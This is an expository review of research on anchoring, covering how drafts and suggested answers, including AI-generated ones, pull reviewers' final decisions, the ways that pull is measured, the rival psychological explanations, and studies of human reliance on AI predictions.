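# How Far Pre-Written Drafts and Suggested Answers Anchor Reviewers' Final Decisions

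## What anchoring is and how the pull of a first answer is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to end up close to a number or answer that the person saw before making it. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, mostly with quiz questions and arbitrary numbers. It may also affect people who review a proposed answer instead of starting from nothing, such as a judge who hears the prosecutor's demand before passing sentence, a pathologist who sees a program's estimate before giving one, or a clerk who edits a letter that a language model drafted. The reviewer makes the final decision in each case, but the draft (the complete answer that the reviewer sees first) may have influenced it. Measuring how much is harder than one might expect.

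The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The wheel looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, as Collins (2025) notes in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

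The effect has been replicated. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans for the number of African countries in the UN rather than the percentage, with anchors of 12 and 65. The mean answers were 26.4 and 48.2. When the same people answered again a few weeks later with the same anchors, the means were 32.0 and 50.8.

Most anchoring experiments since 1974 have kept the two-step procedure in which people compare the target with the anchor and then estimate the target. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, explain that the comparison ensures that people attend to the anchor. But it is not strictly necessary. In one experiment they review, five pages of arithmetic with large numbers raised people's later estimates of cancer incidence without any comparison, while a single page had no effect. The anchor also works best when it could be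 an answer to the question. In another experiment, Toronto residents first considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. Those who then estimated the average resident's contribution gave $14 after the lower anchor and $36 after the higher one, while those who estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100 gave nearly the same answer after either anchor.

A draft meets both conditions without an experimenter having to arrange them, because the reviewer has to read it and it already has the form of the final decision.

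### The anchoring index

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman moved from demonstrating anchoring to measuring it. They needed anchors that were equally extreme for very different questions, so they first had a calibration group estimate every quantity without an anchor. For each quantity, they used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of classic experiments rebuilt for testing AI agents, reports that the study covered 15 quantities, with 53 Berkeley students in the calibration group and 103 in the anchored group.

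The anchoring index is the gap between the median estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the gap between the anchors. For the wheel of fortune:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

The index is 0 when the two groups give the same answer and 1 when their answers are as far apart as the anchors. An index of 0.36 means that the gap between the groups' estimates was a little over a third of the gap between the two spins. The same calculation on the 2025 averages gives 0.41 the first time and 0.35 on the repeat. Jacowitz and Kahneman's own average index was 0.49.

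A high index does not by itself mean a large bias. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran their experiment in a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. When asked to predict Tesla's share price, some players saw the previous Tuesday's low of $326.00 and others saw that day's high of $343.55. Both figures were true and relevant. The mean index was 0.61, higher than Jacowitz and Kahneman's. The players had better reason to move toward the anchor than the Berkeley students did, so their higher index does not suggest that they were less rational.

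The index also describes groups rather than individuals. Nobody in the wheel experiment saw both numbers, so we can't tell which participants moved or how far. *Assimilation to External Cues* compared data sets and found that individual anchoring scores were largely unreliable, while scores for taking advice were reliable. An organisation that used this kind of quiz to identify its most easily anchored reviewers would be selecting them mostly by chance.

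### The weight of advice

Research on advice uses a different measure, which follows one person through the decision. The person gives an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the usual formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge thinks 24 months is the right sentence, reads a recommendation of 36 and settles on 30, the weight on the recommendation is (30 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 0.5, meaning the judge moved halfway toward it. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the recommendation and 1 if the judge adopts it.

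A common benchmark is to give advice a weight of about 0.5, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.32 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 0.37 for neutral and 0.48 for high.

The measure has some problems, and *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists working with AI (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), lists several of them. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. People sometimes move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives values below 0 or above 1, and researchers often clip these to 0 or 1. Averages can also mislead. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice, or from one in which half copied it and half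 ignored it, and the difference matters to anyone designing a review process.

The larger difficulty is knowing the reviewer's first estimate. If the judge in the example had privately thought 30 months was right before reading the recommendation of 36, and then imposed 30, the weight would be 0. The file would still show a recommendation of 36 and a sentence of 30. Only the judge's earlier opinion distinguishes strong influence from none, and people who review drafts almost never write that opinion down. Often they never form one, because the draft is the first thing they open. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes access to the person's own earlier prediction, which most offices don't have.

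There is a partial way round. A variant of the anchoring index needs only one anchor and compares the people who saw it with a control group who saw nothing:

(median with anchor − median of control group) / (anchor − median of control group)

This measure is the weight of advice, except that other people's unaided answer replaces the judge's own. If judges with no recommendation give a median of 24 months, and comparable judges who read "36" give 30, the result is again 0.5. The measure needs a usable control group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* reports that people could hardly guess the prevalence of such diseases without a hint, so the researchers replaced the control median with an official figure. The formula then measures distance from the official figure rather than from an unaided answer.

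### Three things under one name

Writers on AI-assisted work use "anchoring" to mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from switching between these meanings.

Anchoring originally meant the pull of an irrelevant number on people's judgments. Chapman and Johnson restrict their review to such anchors because, if people agree that a number has no bearing on the question and it still moves their answers, the shift can't be defended as a sensible use of evidence. Irrelevant anchors also help rule out the possibility that participants took the number as a hint, assuming the experimenter had a reason to mention it. One experiment cited in the review built anchors from participants' own phone numbers before asking when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe.

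Anchoring differs from using informative advice. A second doctor's estimate, or a program's, usually carries some information, so a reviewer who gives it no weight discards evidence. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, tested whether people distinguish between the two by presenting the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. Across four experiments, people gave the arbitrary numbers some weight, but less than they gave advice. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt described advice to their participants as useless, and the participants still moved towards it, even after the researchers controlled for deliberate use of it.

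When a reviewer gives a good draft a weight of 0.5, some of that weight probably reflects the reviewer's respect for the draft, and some is the pull that a worthless number would also have had. The formula gives only the sum. Separating the two would require knowing what the same reviewers do with a draft they know to be worthless, and few studies of real work include that condition.

Automation bias is accepting automated output, or missing what it fails to flag, without enough checking. Rosbach and colleagues define two kinds of error that it produces. In an error of commission, the person adopts a wrong output, as when a program labels a healthy sample as cancer and the pathologist signs off on it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the program did not flag it, as when a tumour goes unreported because no box appeared around it. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring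 on a program's advice as closely tied to automation bias, and the two often occur together. But a reviewer who signs without reading has not formed a judgment that the advice could pull. Omission errors fit the description of anchoring even less well, since they may involve no number or suggestion at all, and the reviewer simply assumes that nothing is wrong because nothing was flagged. The distinction matters in practice because making people look, a remedy for automation bias, may do little for reviewers who already look and still end up too close to the suggested answer.

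### Why agreement does not show influence

Suppose a hospital reports that its doctors accept 90% of a program's suggestions. The program may have influenced many of those decisions or none of them. If the program and the doctors are both accurate, the doctors might have reached the same answers 90% of the time without seeing the suggestions.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how large the difference can be. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail, and a formula based on age and criminal record recommends one or the other. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the judge was shown the recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where it was shown and 69.9% of the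 943 where it was not, so most of the agreement did not depend on seeing it.

The influence of the recommendation is the difference between the agreement rates with and without it, about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would have happened without it. Unaided judges departed from the formula in about 30% of cases, so showing the recommendation removed about a fifth of the possible disagreements. That seems the fairer measure of influence, since seeing a recommendation cannot change the decision of a judge who already agrees with it.

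The random group without a recommendation makes this possible, and including such a group is one of three designs that can show influence. Another is to give everyone a draft but vary it at random, so that comparable reviewers see "24 months" or "36 months" for the same case. The wheel of fortune experiment worked this way. Because chance decides which version a reviewer gets, the merits of the case cannot explain a difference in final decisions. Where withholding the draft is impractical, this may be the only experiment an organisation can run. However, deliberately varying real sentences or diagnoses would be unacceptable, so researchers have to use invented or closed cases.

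The remaining design records the reviewer's first judgment before the draft appears. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) points out that traditional scoring counts accepting a wrong suggestion as over-reliance, even if the reviewer had already made the same mistake alone and the suggestion changed nothing. With the first answer on record, a researcher can distinguish reviewers who were misled by the advice from those who were already wrong. Two ratios for judging reliance on AI, RAIR and RSR, are calculated from such records.

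This last design gives the most detail about individuals, but answering first can change the effect being measured, because reviewers who have committed themselves to an answer may handle a draft differently from those who haven't. People's answers also shift without any advice. In the 2025 survey by Toubia and colleagues, the low-anchor group's mean rose from 26.4 to 32.0 between two rounds with the same question and the same anchor. A study that attributes every change between first and final answers to the draft will include some of this drift in its estimate, unless it also has a group that answers twice without seeing a draft.

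All three designs show that the draft caused part of the decision, but not that its influence was a mistake. Whether it was depends on how good the draft was and what the reviewer had reason to believe about it.

### When the draft is a text

Neither formula works directly on a paragraph, so researchers have to count something else. The difference between two letters is not a number, as it is between 24 and 36 months.

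The simplest measure is overlap, which is either the share of the draft's words or phrases that survive into the final version or the number of edits between the two. Overlap alone doesn't show that the draft influenced the reviewer, because two lawyers who write separately about the same contract will share plenty of wording. Researchers need to compare it with how much the draft has in common with texts by people who never saw it. Overlap can also miss influence entirely, because a reviewer may rewrite every sentence but keep the whole argument.

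Researchers can address that by counting arguments. Readers list the points each text makes without knowing which texts began from a draft. The researcher then checks whether people who saw the draft make its points more often, and other good points less often, than people who did not. The second comparison matters because a draft may influence people mainly through what it leaves out, which resembles the omission errors of automation bias.

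Errors that reviewers fail to remove are probably the clearest sign of anchoring. If a researcher plants a wrong date or an invented precedent in the draft and it survives review, the reviewer can hardly have arrived at it independently. Planting an error rules out the possibility that the final answer matches the draft because the draft is right, roughly as the wheel of fortune did for numerical estimates. Researchers still can't tell from the surviving error whether the reviewer considered the false claim and believed it or never read that line.

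### Three views of the same movement

Almost all researchers who study anchoring accept that people's final answers tend to move towards what they saw first. They disagree about what this movement means, and hold three main positions.

One view is that seeing an answer biases reviewers, so they end up closer to it than the evidence warrants, even when the answer is worthless. A second view, which Collins defends for AI advice, is that following a first answer is mostly reasonable inference, since drafts and suggestions usually carry information and people have reason to think they do. A third view is that reviewers give suggestions too little weight because they favour their own first opinion over advice that is at least as good.

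## The view that a first answer biases whoever sees it

People who think a first answer biases reviewers claim that anchoring is involuntary, so a reviewer can't simply decide to ignore the draft, and that it is general, so results from quiz questions carry over to expert work. There is very good evidence that anchoring has a large effect, but much weaker evidence about what causes it. The cause matters because a quiz question and a draft letter have little in common unless both trigger the same mental process.

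### How large and how general the effect is

The best evidence on the size of the anchoring effect comes from *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), known as Many Labs, which repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. To test anchoring, the researchers used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest, and the number of babies born each day in the United States. On all four questions and in all 36 samples, people who saw the high anchor gave significantly higher estimates than people who saw the low one.

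Klein and colleagues express the size of each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The values were 1.17 for the distance, 1.79 for Chicago, 2.23 for Everest and 2.42 for births. If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 1.17 would put the average person in the high-anchor group above 88% of the low-anchor group, and a d of 2.42 above 99%. Jacowitz and Kahneman's original figure was 0.93, but they calculated it differently and across 15 questions, so the increase may not mean much. Two other findings in the project, both about how glimpsing a flag or banknotes affects people's political attitudes, did not replicate.

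The anchoring effects varied between samples. Klein and colleagues suggest that some samples knew more than others about Everest or Chicago, which would mean that people rely on an anchor more when they know less. It is also unclear how much of the effect was bias, because the researchers dropped the comparison question and gave people the anchor as information before asking for an estimate. Some people may have taken it as a clue to the answer.

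Arbitrary anchors, like the rigged wheel, are better evidence that the effect is involuntary. German legal professionals proposed longer sentences after rolling a higher number on a pair of dice, which is hard to see as a choice.

The usual evidence that experts do the same in their own field is a 1987 experiment by the management researchers Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. They had estate agents and students tour a real house and estimate its value. The house was listed at $74,900, but participants saw different listing prices. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, give these as $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 and $83,900, or about 12% and 4% below the real price and 4% and 12% above it. Both agents and students valued the house more highly when the listing price they saw was higher.

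The agents' task was fairly close to reviewing a draft. They had plenty of evidence besides the listing price, they valued houses for a living, and the listing price was already in the form of the answer they had to give. They also seem to have been unaware of its influence or unwilling to admit it. A column on interest.co.nz that appears to retell the experiment reports that 81% of the agents said the listing price had no effect on their decision, compared with 63% of the amateurs, although the two groups gave similar prices. These figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the column describes the design a little differently. A later study of agents and students, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for the agents, well above Jacowitz and Kahneman's average of 49%.

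An agent could defend using the listing price, since the seller presumably had some reason for choosing it and it might reflect things a visitor can't see on a tour. But most of the agents said they hadn't used it, which doesn't fit this defence very well.

Anchoring is stronger for some judgments than for others. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack (2004), lists effects on judgments ranging from the temperature in Antarctica to the likelihood of nuclear war. What people will pay for ordinary goods seems to be a partial exception. A well-known experiment from 2003 found that a random number changed how much people would pay, but as Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects*, the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated it and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Numbers that flash by too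 quickly for people to notice may not work either, though this exception doesn't apply to reviewers, who have to read the draft. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), reports that an early finding of this kind failed to replicate.

### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, moves some distance in the direction that seems right. They repeat this until they reach a value that seems plausible.

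One question used to study anchoring was the freezing point of vodka. People tend to think of 0°C, where water freezes, and know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Suppose someone would find anything between −15°C and −35°C plausible. Starting at 0, this person rejects −5 and −10 and stops at −15, the first plausible value. The middle of the range, −25, would probably have been a better guess.

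The adjustment falls short because people enter the range of plausible answers from one side and stop at its near edge. Those who start from a low anchor stop at the bottom of the range, and those who start from a high anchor stop at the top. If everyone had the same range in mind and both anchors lay outside it, the anchoring index would be:

(top of plausible range − bottom of plausible range) / (high anchor − low anchor)

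On this account, the people who watched the wheel of fortune thought anything from 25% to 45% was plausible. The formula also implies that anchoring should be weaker in people who know more, because they find a narrower range of answers plausible. This fits Klein and colleagues' explanation for the differences between their samples.

Strack and Mussweiler point out that the account doesn't easily explain the estate agents' valuations. All four listing prices were plausible for that house. An agent who starts at $77,900 and finds it plausible has no reason to move, so the loop would end with the agent adopting the listing price as the valuation. The account might still explain the average result if some agents adopted the price and others rejected it, but not why an agent would move only part of the way towards a price that seemed reasonable. Most drafts that reach a reviewer are plausible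 too, so the same problem arises when the account is applied to them.

Epley and Gilovich responded by limiting the theory to certain anchors. *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) distinguished self-generated anchors, which people think of themselves, from anchors provided by an experimenter. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C knowing that it is too high. When participants explained how they had reached their answers, they mentioned adjustment only when the anchor was self-generated. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) added that self-generated anchors are useful starting points because they are close to the right answer. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) attributed insufficient adjustment to people stopping once they reached a plausible value.

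FORRT's replication record for the 2006 paper lists one failure and one mixed result. In the mixed one, anchoring itself was robust, but a warning, mental load and enjoying effortful thinking did not affect how far people adjusted.

A draft is a provided anchor. If Epley and Gilovich are right, a reviewer doesn't adjust from it in this way, except perhaps when the reviewer already knows it is wrong. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, doubted that provided anchors differ so fundamentally from self-generated ones. They found that people given an anchor are typically unsure which way to adjust, so they often believe they have already adjusted too far. Someone who thinks a proposed 36-month sentence might be too long or too short could easily end up near 36 months even after much thought.

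Röseler and colleagues tested the step-by-step account more directly. They wrote it as a simple model in which the distance from the anchor depends on how many steps a person has taken:

distance from anchor = number of steps completed × size of each step

People with less time should complete fewer steps and so finish closer to the anchor. The researchers tested this in four studies with 898 participants in total. They preregistered all four, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

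| Participants | Task | Time allowed | Did answers move towards the anchor? | Did less time strengthen anchoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Type the lengths of rivers | 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Yes | No |
| 290 | Mark distances between cities on a line | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, mostly away from it | No |
| 60 | Choose between two counts of a letter | 1 second, or no limit | No clear effect | No |
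| 368 | Type answers to classic quiz questions | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes | No |

In the river study, people received a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor, which was about half or twice the right answer. The time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. Estimates after high anchors were on average 1,629 km longer than estimates after low anchors with the time limit, and 1,507 km longer without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

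Röseler and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people adjust in one direction over time, and that psychologists should discard the current version of the theory. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then back towards it. If so, extra time would not reliably take them further from it.

The result is less complete than the paper's title implies. Two of the four studies found no movement towards the anchor that time pressure could have strengthened, so most of the evidence comes from the 548 people who estimated river lengths or answered quiz questions. Röseler and colleagues also acknowledge that people in a hurry may have taken the same steps faster. The experimenters provided every anchor, so the studies did not test whether people adjust from anchors they think of themselves. This limitation matters less for drafts, which someone else provides.

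The two studies that did not find anchoring may be more relevant to reviewers than the ones that did. Many reviewers accept or reject a label, or choose between two, which is closer to the letter-counting task than to estimating a number. The letter-counting study doesn't establish that these reviewers are safe from anchoring, since only 60 of a planned 100 people took part and the results leaned slightly towards anchoring. But the very large effects in Many Labs come from open questions with numerical answers, and choices between labels may not be affected in the same way.

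### Selective accessibility

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed that an anchor affects which facts come to mind. In their account, a person who compares a quantity with an anchor first tests whether the anchor could be the right answer by recalling facts consistent with it. When the person then has to give an estimate, those facts are still the easiest to recall, and the estimate reflects them.

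Strack and Mussweiler use the length of the Mississippi as an example. Someone deciding whether it is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might picture the whole north-south extent of the United States, while someone given an anchor of 200 miles would only need to picture Louisiana. Both pictures are accurate as far as they go, but they lead to very different estimates. Plausible anchors, such as the listing prices, also have this effect, because people have to check them against the facts. Someone asked whether the river is longer than 25,000 miles can answer from a general idea of how long rivers are, without thinking about the Mississippi in particular.

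This gives selective accessibility an advantage over the simpler idea that the number stays in a person's head and becomes a candidate answer. To separate the two, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a landmark was bigger or smaller than an anchor, then asked them to estimate either the same dimension or a different one. Some students considered whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than the anchor, which was either 150 or 25 metres, and then estimated its height, while others estimated its width. If only the number mattered, switching from height to width should have made no difference, but facts about height are less useful for judging width.

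To put the answers on a common scale, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each was above or below the average answer to its question. When the dimension stayed the same, the high-anchor group averaged 1.20 and the low-anchor group −0.55, a gap of 1.75. When the dimension changed, the averages were −0.20 and −0.44, a gap of 0.24.

This is a neat result, but the experiment was very small, with about eight people in each condition. Another possible explanation is that students took 150 metres as a hint about the gate's height, which they had no reason to apply to its width. Strack and Mussweiler tried to prevent this by telling the students that the anchors were random, though it is hard to know whether everyone believed them.

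Measuring which ideas are active in people's minds would provide more direct evidence. Mussweiler and Strack tried this with word recognition in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). People recognise a word faster when something related is already on their mind. After participants had compared the average price of a car with a high anchor, they were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars. The anchor had apparently brought a particular kind of car to mind, which seemed to explain how seeing an anchor leads to a biased estimate.

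*Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) also offers some indirect support. If the explanation is right, anchoring should disappear when making the estimate would bring the same facts to mind without the anchor, and the paper reports this pattern.

But the direct evidence has not held up. Adam Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments looking for the word-recognition result and did not find it. A fifth, using a different method, also found no evidence for selective accessibility. FORRT lists this as the only replication of the 2000 paper and records it as a failure. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, used a simpler test. After people had compared something with an anchor, he asked them to name an example from the same category. If selective accessibility is right, someone who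 has just been thinking about expensive cars should name an expensive one. Bahník found that anchors did not bring matching examples to mind.

Röseler and colleagues say that these studies have falsified selective accessibility, but that may be too strong. Harris and colleagues question whether the theory implies the word-recognition result, and if it doesn't, failing to find that result is weaker evidence against it. A person could also recall facts about the Mississippi selectively without becoming faster at recognising related words. Still, the original finding was the best reason to think that anchors change what people have in mind, and without it the theory rests mostly on indirect evidence. Anyone who says that a draft "primes" the reviewer is relying on a mechanism that researchers have repeatedly looked for and failed to find.

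### Scale distortion

The marketing researchers Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed a rival explanation in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012). They argued that the anchor changes how a person uses the response scale but not the person's impression of the object.

Suppose someone holds a parcel and has a fairly clear sense of how heavy it feels. If they have just been thinking about 5 pounds, 20 pounds may seem like a lot, so they might say the parcel weighs 15. After thinking about 100 pounds, 20 seems small and they might say 30, even though the parcel feels the same. Under selective accessibility, by contrast, the small anchor would bring to mind facts that made the parcel itself seem lighter.

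One way to test this is to change the units. If the anchor only affects how people use pounds, it shouldn't affect an answer on another scale, whereas a parcel that really seems lighter should seem lighter on any scale. Frederick and Mochon found no anchoring when the anchor and the answer used different units, as their theory predicts, but a larger or better experiment might have found some.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. If the anchor had changed how people use metres, it should have affected estimates of both the height and the width of the Brandenburg Gate, but it mostly affected the dimension that people had compared with it. Mussweiler also found in 2001 that comparison with an anchor still influenced estimates a week later. A single number seems unlikely to change how someone uses a scale for that long, though the participants had not seen other experimental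 anchors in the meantime that might have cancelled the effect.

The three explanations are compatible, and none accounts for everything. Strack and Mussweiler say that anchoring may be better described as an effect than as a single mental process. If so, different kinds of draft could influence reviewers for different reasons.

### What each explanation predicts for a written draft

The theories were developed for numbers, but each can be extended to text. For example, a housing officer might have to answer a tenant's complaint about a winter without heating. The officer opens a draft that rejects most of the complaint and offers £100 in compensation.

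If the insufficient-adjustment explanation is right, the officer edits the letter until it becomes acceptable and then stops. An officer who finds anything from £250 to £600 reasonable would raise a lower offer to £250 and cut an offer of £1,000 to £600. The wording should follow the same pattern, with a harsh draft ending up as firm as the officer can accept and a soft one as generous. The officer removes obvious errors because they make the letter unacceptable, but sends an already acceptable draft almost unchanged, even if the officer would have written something better alone. Officers who know exactly what a proper answer looks like should be less affected, because they accept a narrower range.

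Selective accessibility predicts that the draft will change the officer's reasons as well as the verdict. To check whether rejecting the complaint is right, the officer looks for facts that would justify it and remembers that the tenant missed two appointments with the engineer. The three appointments that the engineer cancelled are in the same file but come to mind less easily. Deleting the draft and starting again wouldn't help much, because the officer would still remember the missed appointments and might make the same case in different words. The theory also implies that thinking of reasons why the draft might be wrong should help. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) report this effect for numerical anchors in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*.

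If scale distortion is right, the £100 affects the amount of compensation and little else. The officer understands the complaint just as well as before and would give the same reasons for the decision. The officer would also judge whether this tenant had a worse winter than another in the same way with or without the draft. The anchor should have no effect if the officer is asked to set compensation in weeks of rent instead of pounds. A draft without figures or ratings would have no effect of this kind, unless words like "minor" and "serious" also work as a scale, which the theory leaves open.

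Researchers could test selective accessibility by showing officers a decision and an amount without reasons, letting them read the file, and asking them to write down their own reasons before deciding. If the draft included reasons, finding them in the final letter wouldn't be enough to confirm selective accessibility, because the officer may have taken them from the draft. If selective accessibility is right, officers who saw "reject, £100" should list more facts against the tenant than officers who saw "uphold, £1,000". The two groups should give much the same reasons but different amounts if only the scale has shifted.

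## The view that following a first answer is mostly reasonable inference

People who defend following a first answer accept that it influences reviewers but don't think this shows a fault. They argue that drafts usually carry information, because a person or a program produced them from the facts of the case, and that someone who receives a proposed answer may assume that whoever proposed it had a reason for choosing it. They also hold that moving towards informative evidence is not an error, even if the evidence later turns out to be wrong.

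Each premise can fail on its own. A language model may write confidently when it is wrong, and a number from a wheel of fortune has no reason behind it. A reviewer may also move further than good evidence justifies. The argument shows that some movement is reasonable, but working out how much requires a calculation.

### Why people treat a number as a hint

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on people assuming that others are cooperating. Listeners expect a speaker to say what is true and supported by evidence, give as much information as they need, keep to the point and be clear. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied these expectations, which Grice called maxims, to psychology experiments. The researcher may consider an anchor arbitrary, but the participant hears a question from someone who presumably had a reason to ask it. Collins gives the example of asking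 people whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died. Someone who doesn't know might sensibly conclude that he lived long enough for the question to be worth asking, and guess too high.

Precise numbers offer a test of this explanation. A cooperative speaker gives an exact figure only when it is warranted, so exactness suggests knowledge. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) found in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* that people were more confident in estimates expressed in finer units, even when the quantity was the same. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was following Grice's maxims.

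Zhang and Schwarz then studied anchors in *The power of precise numbers* (2013). Across three studies, a precise number such as $29.75 influenced later estimates more than a round one such as $30, but only when it came from a person whom participants could assume to be cooperative. When participants believed that an automated procedure had produced the number, its precision made no difference. This is hard to explain if an anchor works only by sticking in the mind, since $29.75 should stick equally well whatever its source. But the studies compared precise anchors with round ones, so they show only that inference accounts for the extra influence of precision, which may be a small part of an anchor's whole effect.

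The result makes it hard to predict how people will treat figures from a language model. Suppose the draft letter to the tenant without heating offers £387.50. If a colleague had written the letter, that figure would suggest that somebody had added up the cost of electric heaters, but a language model can produce it without adding up anything. An officer who thinks of the model as an automated procedure should ignore the extra precision, while one who reads the letter as if a colleague had written it may infer a calculation that never took place. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) also note that precision stops mattering when people doubt the communicator's expertise, so officers who know that the model is bad at arithmetic might be less influenced by the exact figure.

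### How much a disagreement should move the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer has to choose between two answers, such as "eligible" and "not eligible", and is right 70% of the time when working alone. The reviewer has heard that the drafts are right 85% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that drafts are no more likely to be wrong on the cases the reviewer would get wrong alone, 1,000 cases would divide as follows. The last column shows the results if the drafts were actually right only 60% of the time.

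| | Draft right 85% of the time | Draft right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 420 |
| Only the draft right | 255 | 180 |
| Only the reviewer right | 105 | 280 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 120 |
| Share of disagreements in which the draft is right | 255 / 360 = 71% | 180 / 460 = 39% |

A reviewer who believes the 85% figure and knows nothing else about the case should therefore follow the first answer when they disagree with it. Doing so every time would raise correct decisions from 700 to 850. If the true figure is 60%, the same policy would lower them to 600. The reviewer reasons the same way in both cases, and the false figure causes the harm.

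Treating the reviewer's and the program's errors as independent is a simplification, since a badly scanned form might mislead both. But with only two options, whichever is more accurate overall will be right in most of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap. They score the same when they agree, and exactly one is right when they disagree, so any difference between their total scores comes from the disagreements.

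Even if drafts are right more often than the reviewer, the reviewer shouldn't always follow them. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time will be surer of some cases than others. If the reviewer is 90% sure of an answer, and with good reason, a draft that contradicts it has only about a 39% chance of being right, even if drafts are right 85% of the time. The reviewer should follow the draft only when less than 85% sure. This argument wouldn't justify following the draft just as often on the cases the reviewer knows best.

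The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has an independent answer to compare with the draft. When the two agree in the first column, they are right in 595 of 640 cases, or 93%. A reviewer who copies the draft also agrees with it, but is right only 85% of the time. The accuracy of someone who reads the draft first may fall between these rates. If the draft affects how reviewers understand the file, and they then treat their opinion as independent support for the draft, they count the draft twice. Proponents of reasonable inference can defend trusting a draft, but this double counting would be a mistake even if the draft were excellent.

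### An experiment with a misleading accuracy figure

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) reports two experiments on anchoring to AI predictions. The AI was a simple statistical model, so the results can't show how people treat current systems. They are still useful because it is so unclear whether they demonstrate bias.

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using information such as study hours, absences and past failures. They began with 15 practice cases. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases to match, but its accuracy on the full set of test data was 66.5%. For the 36 main cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which left it right 58.3% of the time.

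Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. On the eight reversed predictions, they disagreed with the AI 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that extra time helps people move away from an anchor. The estimated effect was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so the evidence for an effect is fairly weak.

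The second experiment had 479 participants. The researchers trained the AI without three useful pieces of information that the participants could see, and again told them it was 85% accurate when it was really about 60% accurate. People working alone were right 61.9% of the time, and the groups that saw the AI's predictions were right between 61% and 61.9%, so the AI made almost no difference to overall accuracy.

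The average combines two large effects that cancelled out. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right in 61.8% of cases, compared with 36% to 38% in three of the groups that saw its prediction. A fourth group, which also saw that the AI had low confidence, was right in 43.8%. When the AI was right, seeing its prediction helped. Rastogi and colleagues interpreted the lower accuracy on wrong predictions as evidence of anchoring bias.

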